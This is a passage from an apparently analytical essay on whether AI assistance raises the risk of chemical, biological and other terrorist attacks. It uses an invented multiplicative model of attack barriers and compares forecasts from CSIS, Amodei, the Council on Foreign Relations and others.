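The record of chemical attacks suggests that access to information hasn't driven attempts. Incidents in the 1970–2021 dataset peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020–21, even though technical information kept getting easier to find. Islamic State, which used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, lost its territory during the same period, and this probably explains part of the fall. But the data end before ChatGPT was released, and a chatbot can guide a beginner in ways a search engine can't.

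By contrast, Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. He points out that planning and carrying out an attack takes special knowledge, while wanting to cause mass harm does not. If he is right, many people already have the motive, and new attempts should follow fairly quickly once attacks become easier.

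Drone attacks in Mexico offer some support for this. They multiplied after 2020, although the cartels had been violent long before. Some of them probably replaced shootings, but a cartel can use a drone to harass a village it would not have risked sending gunmen into. Cheap drones therefore seem to have led to some additional attacks by groups that were already fighting. This is much weaker evidence that making attacks easier turns peaceful people into attackers.

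Kempkey and colleagues add a reason to expect more attempts by people working alone. A chatbot can answer their questions as a teacher would, without another person learning of the plot.

### A worked example

The chance that an attempt succeeds is itself a product of several chances. Suppose that an attacker has to clear four barriers, with these chances of getting past each one (all the figures in this example are invented):

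- having the necessary knowledge: 0.2
- getting the materials: 0.3
- staying undetected: 0.5
- delivering the attack: 0.4

The chance of clearing all four bottlenecks is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.012, or 1.2 percent. With ten attempts a year, about one attack would succeed every eight years.

| Change | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts a year | Successes a year | Compared with the start |
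|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.012 | 10 | 0.12 | 1 |
| AI raises knowledge to 0.8 | 0.048 | 10 | 0.48 | 4 times |
| AI removes the knowledge barrier completely | 0.060 | 10 | 0.60 | 5 times |
| Knowledge at 0.8, and AI also raises the others to 0.45, 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.108 | 10 | 1.08 | 9 times |
| The same, with twice as many attempts | 0.108 | 20 | 2.16 | 18 times |

Removing one barrier multiplies the chance of success by at most one divided by the original chance of clearing it. For knowledge, the limit is 1 ÷ 0.2, or five. Even with a perfect AI tutor, 94 percent of attempts would still fail at one of the other three barriers.

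The fivefold limit depends on the starting chance of overcoming the knowledge barrier, which nobody knows well. Only about 7 percent of the internet-only novices finished the central tasks in the Boston laboratory trial. If that were the starting chance, removing the barrier would multiply the chance of success about fifteenfold. But the final chance would still be 6 percent, because it would depend only on the other three barriers. Estimating how hard those barriers are is therefore more useful than estimating how much AI teaches.

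In the example, modest help with the other three barriers also raises the chance of getting past each one by no more than half, but together these gains multiply the chance of success by 2.25. Doubling the number of attempts then doubles expected harm, just as doubling the chance of success would. If successful attacks also became 50% more deadly, expected harm would be 27 times its starting level.

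Different barriers stop different attackers, so a single policy won't work against all of them. Steph Guerra, a RAND researcher quoted in ADF Magazine, thinks that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with little money or expertise, but that a well-funded group is more likely to be put off by higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

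The example treats the barriers as independent, but a group that is good at one thing is often good at others. Suppose half of all groups are capable, with chances of 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 of getting past the four barriers, and half are weak, with chances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The average for each barrier is the same as before, but capable groups succeed 7.4 percent of the time and weak ones almost never, so the overall rate is 3.7 percent instead of 1.2 percent. Multiplying the averages understates the starting risk.

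The simple calculation also distorts the effect of AI. If AI raises knowledge to 0.8 for everyone, the overall success rate rises from 3.7 to 8.6 percent. This is a 2.3-fold increase, compared with fourfold in the simple calculation, but it adds more successful attacks (5 per hundred attempts instead of 3.6). Nearly all of the additional successes come from the capable groups, although the weak groups improved sixteenfold.

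Sometimes clearing one barrier makes another harder. Buying more materials leaves more records, and recruiting an expert adds a person who could expose the group. Multiplying the chances of clearing each barrier then overstates the chance of success.

The people AI brings in may also be less able than those who were already trying. If the ten extra attempts in the last row came from beginners with a 3 percent chance of success, there would be about 1.4 successes a year instead of the 2.2 in the table.

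Groups can also choose an easier route. Suppose a group mainly wants publicity and could carry out a shooting with a 60 percent chance of success. If AI raised its chance of succeeding with an exotic weapon from 1 to 11 percent, the group wouldn't change its plans, so the increase would add no harm. This is a major reason to think that calculations about exotic weapons overstate the harm AI will add.

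But the multiplication can also understate the danger, because groups can switch to a different kind of attack. A group that can't get materials may turn to an attack that doesn't need any, such as ransomware against a hospital. The limit of five applies only to a group that sticks to one route, and AI may help a group most by making a different route possible. A defence that blocks one kind of attack also prevents less harm than it appears to, because some attackers will try something else.

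Groups can learn from failed attempts, as the IRA's mortar crews and Aum's chemists did. If a group has a constant 1.2 percent chance of success on each attempt and tries up to five times, it has a 6 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure multiplies the chance on the next attempt by 1.5, that rises to 15 percent. Estimates that ignore this learning therefore understate the danger from persistent groups. AI could increase the effect by helping a group work out what went wrong. But a failure can also kill or expose the people who would have learned from it, which prevents another attempt.

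The severity figure is the least reliable of the three because a few attacks cause a large share of the harm. In the 1970–2021 dataset, the Tokyo attack accounts for about half of all injuries across 353 incidents. The true share is probably higher, because the attack sent thousands of people to hospital and the dataset counts only 500 injuries from it.

Suppose that 99 attacks in 100 kill five people and one kills 5,000 (invented figures again). The average is about 55 deaths. A sample of 50 past attacks has a 61 percent chance of including no large attack, in which case its average would be five. Past averages are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although one that includes a large attack will be too high. If AI raised the chance of a large attack from one in 100 to two in 100, expected deaths would nearly double, while 98 percent of attacks would still kill five people.

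Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems in their assessment. They treat each source of change separately, which understates the total if the sources reinforce one another and overstates it if they count one cause, such as the spread of better AI, under several headings.

### Slow change or a marked rise

CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorists usually adopt technology that businesses and governments have already shown to work, and they will use AI as it becomes part of ordinary software. AI can improve a plan, but it doesn't provide trust, experience or the nerve to carry it out, and untrained attackers often fail because of stress or poor preparation. CSIS therefore expects lower-level attackers to become modestly more competent. It adds that even small improvements matter where lone attackers are already a serious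 danger, or where a capable group attacks often.

States will also benefit, according to CSIS. AI can translate intercepted calls, connect scattered records and spot unusual purchases, though it will also flag innocent people.

Most of the evidence from actual groups fits this forecast. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that Juelich's study reinforced her own finding that terrorists use AI more for practical support than for futuristic weapons. Lawson (2026) goes further in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, arguing that predictions of technological doom are themselves harmful. He says that similar warnings in the late 1990s distracted the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism, and that the House Intelligence Committee repeated the mistake in August 2026 when it warned of "Black Swan" AI risks.

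Amodei expects a much larger change in what individuals and small groups can do. He said Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that its models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Models have improved a great deal since. In the worked example, tripling the knowledge figure would also triple the overall chance of success, to 3.6 percent. But Amodei is concerned about the total risk over millions of users and several years, and about attacks that could kill millions. He would bet against a biological attack happening immediately once AI makes one widely possible.

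Others expect a marked rise for different reasons. *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11, the United States Is Unprepared* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) says that the United States faced mainly al-Qaeda in 2001 and now faces jihadist branches, Iran's proxies, hired criminals, domestic extremists of several kinds and nihilists. In terms of the formula, it forecasts more attempts. It calls drones the most pressing threat, ahead of any use of AI. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reports analysts' view that the jihadist movement can no longer organize an attack as sophisticated as September 11, but that advanced technology has created equally serious dangers.

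The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. CSIS mainly describes typical groups, which have supporters, enemies and methods that work, and its forecast is the better supported one for them. Amodei mainly describes very rare people to whom those restraints don't apply. CSIS accepts that small chances of catastrophe justify "sustained vigilance". Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, similarly think the potential for real mass destruction will persist and may grow, but warn against exaggerating it.

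Where the forecasts conflict, a few years without a catastrophic attack won't show which is right. If the chance of such an attack is 1 percent a year, the chance of a decade without one is 90 percent. If AI has doubled the annual chance to 2 percent, the chance of a decade without an attack is still 82 percent, so such a decade would be very weak evidence against Amodei's forecast. Plots that police interrupt could provide evidence much sooner. If people with no training start acquiring the necessary knowledge and failing only at materials or delivery, AI will have changed what individuals can do, even if nobody has yet died as a result.
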